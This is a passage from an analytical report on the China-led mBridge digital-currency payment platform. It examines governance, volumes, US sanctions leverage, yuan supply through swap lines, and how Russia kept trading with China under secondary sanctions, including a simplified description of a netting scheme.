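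A central bank rarely needs such a crude measure, because it fully controls its own currency. Only the central bank can issue and redeem the currency, and it can decide which foreign banks may hold it, how much and for how long. During the pilot, for instance, Thailand's central bank had its digital baht taken off the platform every evening to comply with rules against currency speculation.

Each central bank also decides which of its country's commercial banks may join and can remove them. Only the Emirati central bank can expel First Abu Dhabi Bank from mBridge, so Washington couldn't get it removed by sending an order to China or Thailand. But the People's Bank of China could forbid First Abu Dhabi Bank to hold e-CNY, which would leave the Emirati bank little reason to stay.

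The rules for removing a central bank are less clear. A steering committee of the member central banks sets policy, and smaller committees handle technology, law, compliance and policy questions. Each central bank signs a contract with an "administrator" and then with its own commercial banks. Neither the 2022 report nor the 2023 update names the administrator or explains how the others could suspend a member. If Washington pressed Thailand and Hong Kong to cut off the UAE, the Emirati central bank would have no published procedure to rely on for protection.

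Few participants can read the details of a payment. When an Emirati bank exchanges dirhams for e-CNY with a Chinese bank, only those two banks and their central banks can see who paid whom and how much. The Thai central bank has a copy of the ledger, but it sees only coded addresses and encrypted data. A central bank can always read payments made in the currency it issues. If a bank in Dubai paid one in Bangkok in e-CNY, China's central bank could read that payment too.

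The United States cannot see mBridge payments directly. BIS lists the New York Fed's innovation centre as an observer as of October 2024, but observers could only use a test version with no real payments. To follow an mBridge payment, American investigators would need intelligence, a cooperative central bank or records from one of the commercial banks.

### Why the BIS left

Agustín Carstens, then head of the BIS, announced on 31 October 2024 that the BIS was leaving mBridge. He was answering a question about whether BRICS countries could use the platform to evade sanctions, an idea he rejected. He said the BIS was leaving because the partners could "carry it on by themselves" after four years, not for political reasons, Graham reports in *BIS to leave cross-border payments platform Project mBridge*.

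Events in the days before the announcement suggest that politics played some part. Vladimir Putin had just proposed a "BRICS Bridge" built on similar technology at the BRICS summit in Kazan. Bloomberg's *BIS Debates Ending Project Eyed by Putin to Undermine Dollar* reported that central bankers and finance chiefs then discussed mBridge, including the option of closing it, at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Washington. One senior policymaker told Bloomberg that it had been a mistake to let China gain the upper hand in such a delicate project.

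The most likely explanation for the BIS's departure is that it had always meant to hand the project over at some point and Putin's speech made it leave sooner. People often attribute the departure to American pressure, but Bloomberg, which found Western officials who were worried, reported no demand from Washington that the BIS withdraw. Carstens's own account is hard to follow, because he thought the partners were ready to continue alone but said the platform was "not mature enough to start operating" and needed many more years. By China's account, banks had been making real payments on it since June.

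The BIS's departure matters to a Gulf host because the BIS had chaired the steering committee and refuses to work with countries under sanctions. Carstens said that its products "should not be a conduit" for sanctions violations. If Washington had sanctioned the UAE while the BIS was chair, the BIS would have had to either break its own rule or stop working with a founding member. The other central banks would now decide how to respond.

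Herbert Poenisch, a former BIS economist, warned in OMFIF's *Central banks’ role in ring-fencing mBridge* (2024) that China or the UAE could pass the technology to Russia and Iran, and he called on the BIS to explain how it would prevent this. Attendees at a banking conference that autumn discussed publishing the software as open source. Unlock Blockchain pointed out that this would ease worries about reliance on China but also help sanctioned countries build their own versions. However, a copy would be useless until other countries' banks agreed to join it.

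The BIS has since put its effort into Project Agorá, a payments experiment with seven central banks, including the New York Fed but none from China or the Gulf.

### Who has run mBridge since

In early November 2024 the steering committee announced that development would continue, according to MNI's *mBridge Project To Move Forward Despite BIS Exit*. The committee still governs the platform. The Bank of Mongolia joined on 9 June 2026 as a full member with the same rights as the founders (Bank of Mongolia, 2026). Mongolia signed the agreement during a meeting between its central bank governor and his Chinese counterpart, Pan Gongsheng, which suggests that Beijing leads recruitment.

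The People's Bank of China's Digital Currency Institute, which develops the e-CNY, has probably maintained most of the software. It chaired the technology committee in 2022, and China supplied the platform's technological backbone, according to Bloomberg Law's *BIS Steps Back From Digital Payment Project Touted by Putin* (2024). The institute also helped launch the new link with the Chinese currency market. The other central banks could inspect and comment on the code during development, so the UAE should at least understand the software it is running.

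In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China was preparing a commercial launch of mBridge (Leahy and Leng 2026, published in Spanish as *China competirá contra el dólar con pagos digitales*). Preparations were advanced but there was no launch date, according to Unlock Blockchain's summary. Sources expected fees to be about half those of conventional systems. A separate company in Hong Kong would oversee operations, but the partners had not yet set it up, according to Electronic Payments International. The reports named Saudi Arabia as one of the platform's backers, although the Saudi central bank says it had stopped taking part a year earlier.

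Businesses already use mBridge, although it has not formally launched. Mu Changchun, who heads the Digital Currency Institute, said in mid-2026 that 49 commercial banks had taken part since June 2024, 21 of them foreign. Shanghai Securities News describes one payment of 415 million yuan to the dairy company Mengniu and another of 1.295 billion yuan to repay a foreign debt. A formal launch would probably change the platform's legal form and prices more than its technology.

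### How far American law reaches

mBridge takes away Washington's most convenient means of enforcement. Crypto Valley Journal's *China-led CBDC platform mBridge surpasses $55 billion in volume* calls the correspondent system the "practical tool" of sanctions enforcement. On mBridge, no American bank has the chance to stop the payment, and OFAC can't freeze e-CNY in an Emirati bank's wallet.

OFAC can still sanction the banks that use the platform. The five UAE participants in the 2022 pilot were First Abu Dhabi Bank, HSBC, Standard Chartered and the local branches of ICBC and Bank of China. All five groups do a lot of business in dollars. If Washington blocked First Abu Dhabi Bank and threatened anyone who dealt with it, HSBC would have to weigh a few payments in yuan against its access to dollar payments through New York. Standard Chartered has particular reason to be careful because in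 2019 it paid about $1.1 billion to American and British authorities, largely over payments for Iranian customers that passed through its Dubai branches.

The platform's rules require each bank to comply with the sanctions laws that apply to it and to mark every transaction as a pass or a fail, so they would not give these banks an excuse to continue. Lu Lei, a deputy governor of the People's Bank of China, listed "compliance" among mBridge's three guiding principles in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *How Cross-Border Digital Payments Can Be Simplified by Project mBridge* (2024). China objects to unilateral American sanctions, so a Chinese bank might interpret the principle differently from HSBC. But a large Chinese bank with a branch in New York would probably still mark the transaction as a fail to protect itself.

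If Washington blocked the Emirati central bank, any foreign bank that accepted a digital dirham would acquire a claim on a blocked institution. An ordinary dirham deposit is a claim on a commercial bank, which Washington might have left alone. An Emirati bank could avoid this problem by paying in e-CNY, but it would first have to get the e-CNY without offering digital dirhams in exchange, for example by borrowing it or receiving it for oil.

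OFAC could also block the planned company in Hong Kong and warn banks that using its services would put their dollar accounts at risk. It gave a similar warning in November 2024 about SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT. The ledger would survive the blocking of its operator, since the central banks have their own nodes. During the pilot, the software relied largely on widely available open-source programs, so losing American suppliers might be only a nuisance. But banks in Thailand, which trades heavily with the United States, might disconnect out of caution.

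The platform would be most useful to a sanctioned host if it worked with banks that had almost no business in New York. The People's Bank of China alone decides which Chinese banks may join, so it could admit the Bank of Kunlun or a new bank created for the purpose. The UAE could admit a similar bank. Washington would have little left to threaten those two banks with, but it could still penalise the companies that used them. A factory in Shanghai that also sold to American customers might therefore refuse payment from such a bank.

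Secrecy would help too. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Bloomberg that systems like BRICS Bridge could eventually help China and Russia hide sensitive transactions from Western authorities. A small flow of payments for spare parts might well go unnoticed. Payments for a whole country's food and machinery would be much harder to hide, because ships and customs records would reveal the trade even if the ledger did not.

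### Relying on Beijing instead

Digital yuan made up about 95 per cent of the platform's volume in January 2026, according to Crypto Valley Journal. An Emirati bank that used mBridge to avoid US sanctions would therefore be using mostly Chinese money, and Beijing could reduce the supply at any time without announcing sanctions or winning a vote in the steering committee. The People's Bank of China could lower the limit on how much digital yuan foreign banks may hold, or tell Chinese banks to stop selling it for dirhams.

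Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), of Tsinghua University, present mBridge as part of China's own financial system. They group it with the e-CNY and CIPS, China's payment system for ordinary yuan, in a three-part structure that they say can help China shape international rules. The other central banks may see mBridge as a joint project among equals, but they have less to gain from it than China and contribute less of its traffic.

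China also has its own platform, CBETS, a network for cross-border payments in e-CNY. In June 2026, 26 financial institutions signed up for direct access to it. Jiang (2026) explains in *China advances digital yuan internationalization as 26 institutions join cross-border platform* that a Chinese company developed and operates CBETS. Zeng Gang, a Chinese finance researcher, told Shanghai Securities News that the two systems complement each other because central banks build and govern mBridge together, while CBETS gives China more flexibility and autonomy. If the UAE tried to use its seat on the mBridge committee to resist a Chinese demand, Beijing could move more of its traffic to CBETS.

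The UAE would be less exposed to China than it is to the United States today. Most of its savings are outside China, and the People's Bank of China can't freeze digital dirhams or remove an Emirati bank from the ledger. The Emirati central bank also runs its own node, so it could in principle exchange dirhams for baht or Hong Kong dollars without using yuan. But Thai and Hong Kong banks would have to be willing to make those exchanges, and they would be among the first to fear American penalties.

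With its dollars frozen and most foreign banks afraid to deal with it, the UAE would depend more on China and have to accept whatever exchange rate and limits China set for the yuan. China could also ask for the most advanced chips, which American export controls keep out of the country. A Gulf government that had just taken over a campus full of these chips could offer them in exchange.

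## How much Gulf trade mBridge could carry under sanctions

mBridge has recently moved about $45 billion a year, which is 8 per cent of what the UAE spends on imported goods. Most of that money probably went between mainland China and Hong Kong. The platform could grow to handle more Gulf trade, but an Emirati importer could use it mainly to pay suppliers who accept yuan, and the importer's bank would first have to find the yuan.

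### The UAE's payments and the Jisr platform

In January 2024 the UAE's central bank, a member of mBridge since 2021, sent money to China. Gulf News' *UAE conducts first government transaction using Digital Dirham* calls this the bank's first cross-border payment in digital dirhams, although Emirati banks had exchanged small sums in the 2022 pilot. Live Bitcoin News puts the amount at 50 million dirhams ($13.6 million), enough to pay for about 15 minutes of the country's goods imports.

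The UAE's federal finance ministry and Dubai's finance department made the first government payment in digital dirhams on 11 November 2025, according to *Ministry of Finance and Dubai Finance conduct first government transaction using Digital* (UAE Ministry of Finance, 2025). *UAE makes first Digital Dirham transaction in milestone for digital economy* (Essaid, 2025) reports that a Dubai official said the payment ran over mBridge. Both parties were Emirati, so the payment tested the link between government accounts and the platform, but not whether a foreign bank would accept dirhams.

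Eight days later Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice-president and the chairman of its central bank, launched a platform called Jisr (Arabic for "bridge") with a live payment to China. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Mansour bin Zayed executes first direct digital payment* (2025) calls it the "first-ever" such payment between the two countries. But the UAE had already sent China digital dirhams in January 2024, so it can only have been the first on Jisr. At the same event the two countries linked their instant-payment systems, so Chinese residents of the UAE can send money home at any hour. Their central banks also signed a memorandum on cross-border payments.

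It is unclear how Jisr relates to mBridge. *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261201)* (kiffmeister, 2026) describes Jisr as a system on which central banks settle payments in their own digital currencies under shared governance rules, which fits mBridge equally well. Jisr may be an Emirati name for the same system or a second system with a similar design. If it is separate, the UAE would have more say over who could stay connected during a dispute with Washington, but the People's Bank of China would still control the supply of e-CNY.

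Azerbaijan's central bank joined Jisr on 30 November 2026, and Azerbaijani banks will be able to pay in any digital currency available there. Earlier that month, Commercial Bank of Dubai announced that it and Bank of China had sent each other digital dirhams over Jisr, Emarat Al Youm reported. This is evidence that a large Chinese bank will handle the Emirati currency in normal times. But the announcement also suggests that the service is not yet routine, because banks don't usually announce individual transfers once it is.

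### Saudi Arabia's departure

Saudi Arabia's central bank joined mBridge as an observer in 2023 and became a participant in 2024. It left on 13 May 2025, but few people outside the project knew until the *Financial Times* reported the exit in September 2026. *What to watch as China prepares its digital yuan for prime time* (Chhangani, 2026) still included the bank among the participants in January 2026, as did *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform's largest transfers yet* (Wu, 2026) in July.

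Saudi Arabia's central bank told the *Financial Times* that it had joined mBridge as part of its research on digital currencies and had completed its proof of concept "as planned" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *China suffers another setback in effort to de-dollarize global finance as anchor*). By that account, Saudi Arabia never promised to stay in mBridge once it was used commercially.

Trump arrived in Riyadh to announce an arms deal on the day the Saudi central bank's trial ended. The timing makes American pressure plausible, but a person familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that it would be "inaccurate to draw any wider inference" from the exit, given the kingdom's limited role. Another source said the central bank wanted to end its public involvement but was still in discreet contact with the project, according to Ya Libnan's *Saudi Arabia quits China-led mBridge digital currency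 project, FT reports* (2026). Both sources could be right, since the central bank may have finished its trial on schedule and then decided that a public role was no longer worth the trouble it might cause in Washington.

American pressure on mBridge's members has some precedent. Ma notes an earlier *Financial Times* report that the US had lobbied for the BIS to leave mBridge, although the BIS denies that its exit was political.

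Quiet contact with mBridge could save Saudi Arabia some time if it needed the platform after a takeover, because its staff would know the software. It would still have to rejoin, issue digital riyals and connect its commercial banks while Washington was cutting off those banks' dollar accounts. There is no public evidence that anyone has ever paid for goods in digital riyals.

The kingdom also discusses payments with China through the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Gulf monarchies. Their central bank governors met their Chinese counterpart in Bangkok on 14 October 2026 and promised more cooperation on local currencies and cross-border payments, according to Yicai's *潘功胜行长出席中国与海合会第四次央行行长会并举行系列双边会见* (2026). The governors set no public target for either.

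### How much money has crossed the platform

By November 2025 mBridge had carried payments worth $55.49 billion, according to Chhangani of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute. PYMNTS's *Cross-Border Payments Platform Project mBridge Processed $55.49B in Transaction Volume* gives the number of payments as 4,047, an average of about $14 million each. The total is about 2,500 times the 2022 pilot's, but the pilot was so small that almost any regular commercial use would have produced a huge multiple.

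China's figure is higher. According to Shanghai Securities News, Mu Changchun of China's central bank said in June 2026 that mBridge had carried nearly 500 billion yuan from June 2024 to the end of 2025. Kim (2026), in *China's mBridge CBDC Platform Settled $69bn in 18 Months, PBOC Official Says*, converts this to $69 billion. The platform would have needed several times its usual volume to go from $55 billion to $69 billion in the last weeks of 2025, so the two totals were probably counted differently.

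Sources differ on whether a third figure, 600 billion yuan ($88.6 billion) for June 2026, covers the whole platform or only Bank of China. Wu's article gives it as the platform total, while Zhu (2026), in *突破6000亿元！中国银行接连落地多笔百亿级"货币桥"跨境交易*, gives it as the total for Bank of China alone. If it covers the whole platform, traffic slowed from about 27 billion yuan a month to about 17 billion in the first half of 2026. That would be surprising, because banks were signing up more customers at the time. By the end of June, Industrial Bank, a large Chinese lender, offered mBridge payments at 38 branches and served 176 per cent more companies this way than a year earlier. Zhu's version is therefore more likely, although Bank of China may have counted some payments to its own subsidiaries both when sent and when received.

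A few very large transfers make up much of the volume. In June 2026 Bank of China's Shenzhen branch sent 11.3 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) abroad for one company. In July its Fujian branch received an even larger payment in Hong Kong dollars, which the bank called a record for the platform. Wu puts it at more than $1.7 billion, while Zhu reports only that it exceeded HK$10 billion ($1.3 billion). Together the two payments nearly equalled the platform's average monthly volume in 2024 and 2025. A Gulf state could evidently settle a very large bill over mBridge if it had enough yuan and a bank willing to take part.

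No published total separates Gulf payments from those between mainland China and Hong Kong. In Chhangani's figures, the e-CNY's share was 95.3 per cent, which leaves at most about $2.6 billion for dirhams, since that sum also includes Hong Kong dollars, Thai baht and any other currencies. Gulf companies may have sent or received more in e-CNY, but evidence from Fujian, a big exporting province, suggests the flow is small. Fujian made its first outgoing mBridge payment to the UAE only in June 2026, two years after live payments began, according to Xiamen Daily's *福建省内首笔中国-阿联酋货币桥汇款落地* (2026). The Bank of China branch that handled it had by then settled 4.6 billion yuan ($680 million) with Hong Kong, Thailand and the UAE combined.

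Chinese banks want this business. Mao Qiongye, a manager at Bank of Ningbo, recommends mBridge for yuan payments to companies in Thailand or the UAE and said in November that it was entering a phase of rapid growth, according to National Business Daily's *宁波银行北京分行国际业务部副总经理毛琼叶：mBridge已迈入规模放量的关键发展阶段* (2026). Chhangani expects the platform to be used increasingly for trade in energy and other commodities, which would bring in more Gulf companies.

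### A year of mBridge beside a year of imports

The UAE imported about $540 billion of goods in 2024, according to the World Trade Organization. Mu's total of $69 billion over about 18 months is roughly $45 billion a year. If every payment on mBridge had been for Emirati imports, the platform would have covered 8 per cent of them, or about a month's worth.

Capacity may be higher if the 600 billion yuan is Bank of China's traffic alone. If the bank had handled half of the platform's traffic by the end of 2025, or 250 billion yuan, it would have moved another 350 billion in the next six months. That would be a pace of about $100 billion a year, or 19 per cent of Emirati imports, before counting the other banks' payments.

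A country under sanctions could also manage with fewer imports. The UAE re-exports about $200 billion of foreign goods a year, such as phones and gold that pass through Dubai, and it could give up much of that trade without leaving its residents short. Its other imports come to $340 billion, which is more than seven times $45 billion. Food alone would fit easily within the $45 billion, since the UAE spends in the low tens of billions of dollars a year on it. But much of that food comes from India, Brazil and Australia, where sellers rarely ask for yuan.

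The number of payments could be a bigger problem than their value. mBridge handled seven or eight a day between June 2024 and November 2025. If the average Emirati import payment is $100,000, an illustrative figure, the country makes about 15,000 a day. The software may be able to handle that many, but the banks at both ends also have to check each payment for sanctions risks, and after a takeover they would want to examine anything Emirati much more closely. A host could reduce the number by having one state company buy food and medicine in bulk, as governments often do in wartime.

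### Suppliers who would accept yuan

A Chinese factory has good reason to accept yuan because it pays its workers and most of its suppliers in the currency. Xia (2026), in *UAE banker says financial connectivity to power UAE-China cooperation*, reports that non-oil trade between the UAE and China reached $111.5 billion in 2025, up nearly 25 per cent. Even if all of that had been Emirati imports, it would have equalled only about a fifth of the UAE's total imports in 2024. Chinese customs recorded about $66 billion of exports to the UAE in 2024, or 12 per cent of that total.

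The share of imports that the UAE could pay for in yuan is

s = c·a + (1 − c)·b

where c is China's share of imports, a is the proportion of imports from China whose sellers would accept yuan from a sanctioned buyer, and b is the same proportion for imports from everywhere else. With c at 0.12 and imports at $540 billion, the results are:

| Who accepts yuan | Share of imports (s) | Value a year | Multiple of mBridge's recent pace |
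|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Chinese suppliers, nobody else | 6% | $32bn | 0.7 |
| All Chinese suppliers, nobody else | 12% | $65bn | 1.4 |
| All Chinese suppliers and a tenth of the others | 21% | $112bn | 2.5 |
| All Chinese suppliers and a quarter of the others | 34% | $184bn | 4.1 |

The second row is a reasonable central case. Some Chinese exporters would refuse an Emirati order because they also sell to American customers, while some companies in countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia would accept yuan because they buy parts from China. The last row looks optimistic because the yuan's share of international payments sent over SWIFT was about 3 per cent in 2025, and a supplier that rarely uses the currency is unlikely to start using it to trade with a buyer under American sanctions.

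In the first three rows, the UAE could pay for no more than about a fifth of its imports in yuan. The second and third rows would require a larger mBridge, but China could probably expand it that far within a year or two if it wanted to. For the rest of its imports, the UAE would need dollars or euros that Washington and its allies hadn't frozen, a local currency such as the rupee, or a middleman willing to buy the goods for dollars and resell them for yuan. A middleman would charge for the risk, and Washington could sanction it too.

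Saudi Arabia would start from a better position if it rejoined the platform. It imports about $230 billion of goods a year and, judging by Chinese customs figures, gets more than a fifth of them from China. Chinese factories can supply cars, phones and machine parts in almost any quantity, so both countries could replace some Western goods with Chinese ones and raise c. They would find it harder to replace Western medicines or parts for American aircraft.

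### Where the yuan would come from

The UAE could earn yuan by selling oil, gas and plastics to China. Chinese customs recorded about $36 billion of imports from the UAE in 2024. Even if Chinese buyers had paid for all of them in yuan, the UAE would have been $30 billion short of what it needed to pay for Chinese goods that year. Saudi Arabia sold China about $57 billion of goods and bought about $50 billion, so it could have paid for all its Chinese imports and kept a small surplus. These figures predate the war, and the fighting around the Strait of Hormuz has probably reduced what both countries can sell.

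Emirati banks handle more yuan than they used to. At Rakbank, a mid-sized bank from Ras Al Khaimah, the yuan settlement business grew nearly tenfold in 2025, its chief executive told Xia. The bank also supplies yuan to other financial institutions. It didn't disclose the sums, and the business may still be small if it started from a low base. Rakbank gets its yuan from trade and from other banks, so it would run short along with its customers if Chinese banks stopped dealing with the UAE.

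A swap line with the People's Bank of China could fill part of the gap without involving an American bank. The UAE first signed such an agreement in 2012 and last renewed it in November 2023, for 35 billion yuan over five years. Saudi Central Bank (2023) announced a three-year line of up to 50 billion yuan on 20 November 2023. It was due to expire in November 2026, and there is no public sign of a renewal. The two central banks can extend it by mutual agreement, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and Saudi Arabia sign currency swap accord to foster bilateral commerce*.

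China has been renewing and adding swap lines elsewhere in the Gulf. In October 2026, Qatar extended its agreement for the third time, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar Central Bank, People's Bank of China sign agreement to extend local* (2026). On 2 November, Oman signed a five-year line and a memorandum on digital currencies, according to Xinhua's *China, Oman sign currency swap agreement to deepen financial cooperation* (2026). The lack of a Saudi announcement may therefore be due more to a delay or a choice in Riyadh than to Chinese reluctance.

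| Central bank | Limit | Value at the November 2026 rate | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 35bn yuan | $5.2bn | To November 2028 |
| Saudi Arabia | 50bn yuan | $7.4bn | Due to end in November 2026 |
| Oman | 30bn yuan | $4.5bn | To November 2031 |
| Argentina, for comparison | 130bn yuan | $19.4bn | To August 2031 |

The full Emirati line would pay for about four weeks of imports from China. If the UAE were also paid in yuan for all its exports to China, the line would cover the rest of the import bill for about nine weeks.

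Argentina's experience suggests that a country may not be able to use the full amount of its swap line. Its central bank renewed the line in August 2026, but only 35 billion of the 130 billion yuan, or 27 per cent, is active (BCRA, 2026). The same proportion of the Emirati line would be $1.4 billion, about a week of imports from China. Still, Argentina used its yuan in 2023 to pay for imports and to make a payment to the IMF, so a swap line can help in a crisis. But Argentina was short of dollars, not under American sanctions, and its lenders had no reason to fear accepting its money.

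China could make the Emirati swap line much larger whenever it wished, because its central bank creates yuan. Covering the whole $30 billion gap for a year would take about 200 billion yuan, which China could manage. In return, the People's Bank of China would hold dirhams while the UAE's dollar reserves were frozen, and it might never recover the dirhams' full value. China's political leaders would decide whether to lend that much, and they could ask for something in exchange.

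### How China's capital controls limit the yuan's use

China lets companies move yuan across its border fairly freely to pay for goods, as long as they can document the trade, but it controls investment and borrowing more tightly. These controls make the yuan less attractive to a supplier outside China, who may struggle to find a good use for a large balance. A Brazilian soybean exporter could spend yuan on Chinese fertiliser or sell it to a bank, but it can't move money in and out of Chinese assets as easily as it could move dollars in and out of American ones.

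The controls also apply to mBridge, and investment payments have to meet them before entering the platform. Chinese companies invest through mBridge, and Industrial Bank recently used it to move 500 million yuan within minutes for the purchase of a stake in a company. But if an Emirati bank wanted to borrow several billion yuan from a Chinese bank after a takeover, regulators in Beijing could delay the loan with ordinary paperwork, without mentioning the dispute with Washington.

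Yuan moves more freely outside mainland China. Hong Kong's banks hold roughly 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) in deposits, and the UAE could try to buy some of it with euros, gold or any dollars it still controlled. But the banks would have to be willing to sell to a sanctioned country, and many of them depend on dollar business. Heavy Emirati buying could also drive up the price of yuan in Hong Kong unless the People's Bank of China supplied more.

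A Gulf state that earned more yuan than it spent would face limits on what it could do with the surplus. Saudi Arabia could buy Chinese government bonds, which are open to foreign central banks. But Beijing could later stop it from selling the bonds or withdrawing the proceeds, as Washington can with Treasury bonds.

### The separate e-CNY transfer service

Gulf banks may not need mBridge to pay in digital yuan. *China accelerates digital yuan push* (Li, 2026) reports that the 26 institutions that joined CBETS, China's own e-CNY service, in June 2026 included banks operating in Qatar, though these may be local branches of foreign banks. CBETS therefore gives China a digital payment route to a Gulf state whose central bank has not joined mBridge.

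CBETS runs around the clock and can connect to foreign central and commercial banks. A Gulf bank on it would send e-CNY directly to a bank in China. CBETS handles only Chinese money, unlike mBridge. If the UAE were sanctioned and Thailand or Hong Kong became nervous about keeping it on mBridge, CBETS would be a useful second route. It would not protect the UAE if China decided to stop payments, because the People's Bank of China manages it.

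CIPS, China's system for ordinary yuan, is far larger than mBridge or CBETS. According to Kim, it carried 674 billion yuan a day in May 2026, which is more than mBridge carried in total in its first year and a half of live payments. The UAE already has access to CIPS, because First Abu Dhabi Bank signed up as a direct participant in June 2025. But more than 80 per cent of CIPS payments still rely on SWIFT messages. If European governments joined the sanctions and ordered SWIFT to disconnect Emirati banks, mBridge and CBETS would be more useful than their present size suggests, since neither needs SWIFT to move e-CNY.

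## How Russia and Iran fared under sanctions with the same ties

Russia and Iran are full members of both BRICS and the SCO and are under heavy American sanctions. Neither organisation replaced the money they lost or kept their payments moving. Trade with China helped them far more, but it brought delays and high fees, and their oil sold at low prices. Both countries also had years to adapt, which a Gulf host probably would not have.

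### A development bank that stopped lending to its founder

On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the New Development Bank (2022) announced that it was putting new business in Russia on hold. Russia owned nearly a fifth of the bank but could not block the decision, because no member has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority and the rest need two-thirds of the votes, according to the *2026 Credit Rating Report for New Development Bank* by CCXI (2026), a Chinese rating agency.

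The New Development Bank depended more on American investors than on Russia. It borrows by selling long-term dollar bonds and passes the low interest rate on to its borrowers. In July 2022 Fitch cut the bank's credit rating from AA+ to AA because of its Russian links and the risk of losing access to the US capital market, BusinessLIVE (2022) reported. The bank returned to the long-term dollar market only in April 2023, with a $1.25 billion bond. It promised to spend the money on green projects in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, the founding members other than Russia, according to Fitch Ratings' *New Development Bank* (2024). A month later Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, told TASS that limits on the bank's own borrowing had contributed to the suspension of its Russian projects.

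Russian borrowers have received no new loans from the bank since 2022 but have kept repaying their old ones. They pay roubles to another international financial institution, which converts them and credits the bank in dollars. Putin issued a special exemption so that they could repay most of the loans in full and on time. The bank's Russian exposure was still about $2 billion in September 2025, CCXI found.

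The bank may start lending to Russia again in 2027. Siluanov said in May 2026 that its board had found a way to resume, but in June a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, was still complaining about some of the bank's practices, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. In September the bank's president, Dilma Rousseff, told Putin she thought the bank had found a way to end a "deep injustice" to Russia, RIA Novosti reported.

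Russia's federal budget includes an expected $84.4 million from the New Development Bank, partly for small historic towns and the court system, according to BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *BRICS New Development Bank May Resume Lending to Russian Projects*. That is only about 4 per cent of the $2 billion in capital that Russia has paid in. The finance ministry cautions that even this amount depends on sanctions and on the bank's links with Western markets.

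The UAE has a weaker position in the bank than Russia does. It joined as a non-borrowing member, so it would presumably have to change its status before it could ask for a loan.

The bank could now lend yuan to a sanctioned member more easily than in 2022. By February 2026 it had 49.5 billion yuan (about $7 billion) of bonds outstanding in China, compared with $10 billion under its main international programme. But it had just sold another $2 billion of dollar bonds, and it would not want to alarm the buyers by lending to a sanctioned member.

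### Chinese banks after December 2023

On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury punish foreign banks for handling payments for Russia's arms industry. The Treasury could close such a bank's correspondent accounts in the United States or block the bank altogether. Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo named banks in China, Turkey and the UAE as potential targets, according to Curtis' *U.S. to Impose Secondary Sanctions on Non-U.S. Banks* (2023).

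Banks in all three countries, and in Central Asia, reportedly began to delay or refuse Russian payments (Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions*). The UAE joined BRICS ten days after Biden signed the order, so Emirati banks were turning away a fellow member's money within months of the country joining. Indian or Chinese banks might one day refuse Emirati money for the same reason, the risk of US secondary sanctions.

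In China, Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, the leading bank for Russian importers, stopped all business with Russia and Belarus. Newsweek reported that three of the four largest state banks, ICBC, China Construction Bank and Bank of China, stopped accepting payments from sanctioned Russian banks but apparently still dealt with others. The banks also demanded extensive documents from buyers and sellers, which caused long delays. By spring 2024 many of them, including ICBC, were also refusing yuan payments, according to BOFIT (2024).

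Using a Chinese payment system didn't solve the problem. The Moscow Times' *Despite Putin’s Boasts, US Sanctions Threat Cuts Vital Chinese Exports to Russia* (2024) repeats accounts that two Russian businessmen gave to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. One said that his Chinese bank had first stopped payments for a list of goods and then, several weeks later, ended all settlements with Russia, whatever the goods or the currency. The other said that this included payments through CIPS, the Chinese system, and SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT. He said that the Americans might not see the payments, but the bank's Western partners could ask for records that showed them.

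An Emirati bank could have the same trouble on mBridge, because a correspondent bank in New York can still ask a Chinese bank about its business with the UAE and close the Chinese bank's account if the answer is unsatisfactory.

In June 2024 Washington extended the order to dealings with almost any Russian company or bank that it had blocked. By August, Chinese state banks had reportedly stopped Russian transactions "en masse", leaving billions of yuan held up (The Moscow Times' *Delays and Rising Costs Hamper Russia-China Trade in August* (2024)). The threat alone had deterred banks for more than a year before the Treasury first used the order against one, Kyrgyzstan's Keremet Bank, in January 2025. Kyrgyzstan is an SCO member.

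### How Russia kept trading

Despite the refusals, trade between Russia and China reached a record $245 billion in 2024. It fell by about 7 per cent in 2025 but was still far larger than before the invasion. Russia bought $125.2 billion of goods from China and Hong Kong in 2023, compared with $54 billion four years earlier, and its purchases then levelled off, according to B4Ukraine, a coalition of campaign groups.

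Russia's total imports fell by about 8 per cent in the first eight months of 2024. China supplied about 40 per cent of those imports, and its exports to Russia were roughly the same as a year earlier. OSW's *Russia's weak spot* (2024) concludes that the payment problems had not yet changed Russia's foreign trade significantly.

The yuan became the main currency of Russia's foreign trade. BOFIT put its share of Russia's trade with China at nearly a quarter for 2023, while Russian officials say that roubles and yuan together account for more than 90 per cent of it.

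Chinese banks treated Russian customers differently depending on what they traded. Oil and grain exporters reported no trouble getting paid, and bankers told Reuters that payments in "priority areas" were still going through because both governments wanted them to. Trade in consumer goods nearly halted. If China treated the UAE the same way, Abu Dhabi's national oil company would probably be paid, but Chinese banks might refuse a payment from a Dubai shop that imported toys.

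Small banks handled some of the payments that large ones refused. After Putin visited Beijing in May 2024, specially authorised banks in Chinese border regions let Russian companies open accounts, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia, China found workarounds for payments despite sanctions, Reuters reports*. These banks had little US business to lose. The European Union sanctioned two of them in July 2025, and China responded by sanctioning two Lithuanian banks. China has not retaliated in this way on behalf of Russian banks.

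Large Russian banks also built a netting system called the China Track. Netting sets debts against each other so that less money has to cross the border. Suppose a Chinese refinery owes a Russian oil company 100 million yuan, and a Russian retailer owes a Chinese factory 90 million. In simplified form, the system works like this:

1. The refinery pays 100 million yuan to an agent of the Russian bank. The agent is a company registered in a country on good terms with Russia.
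2. The bank sets the two debts against each other, and another of its agents pays the factory 90 million yuan.
3. In Russia, the retailer gives the bank roubles worth 90 million yuan, and the bank passes them to the oil company.
4. Only the remaining 10 million yuan has to reach Russia or wait for another importer who needs it.

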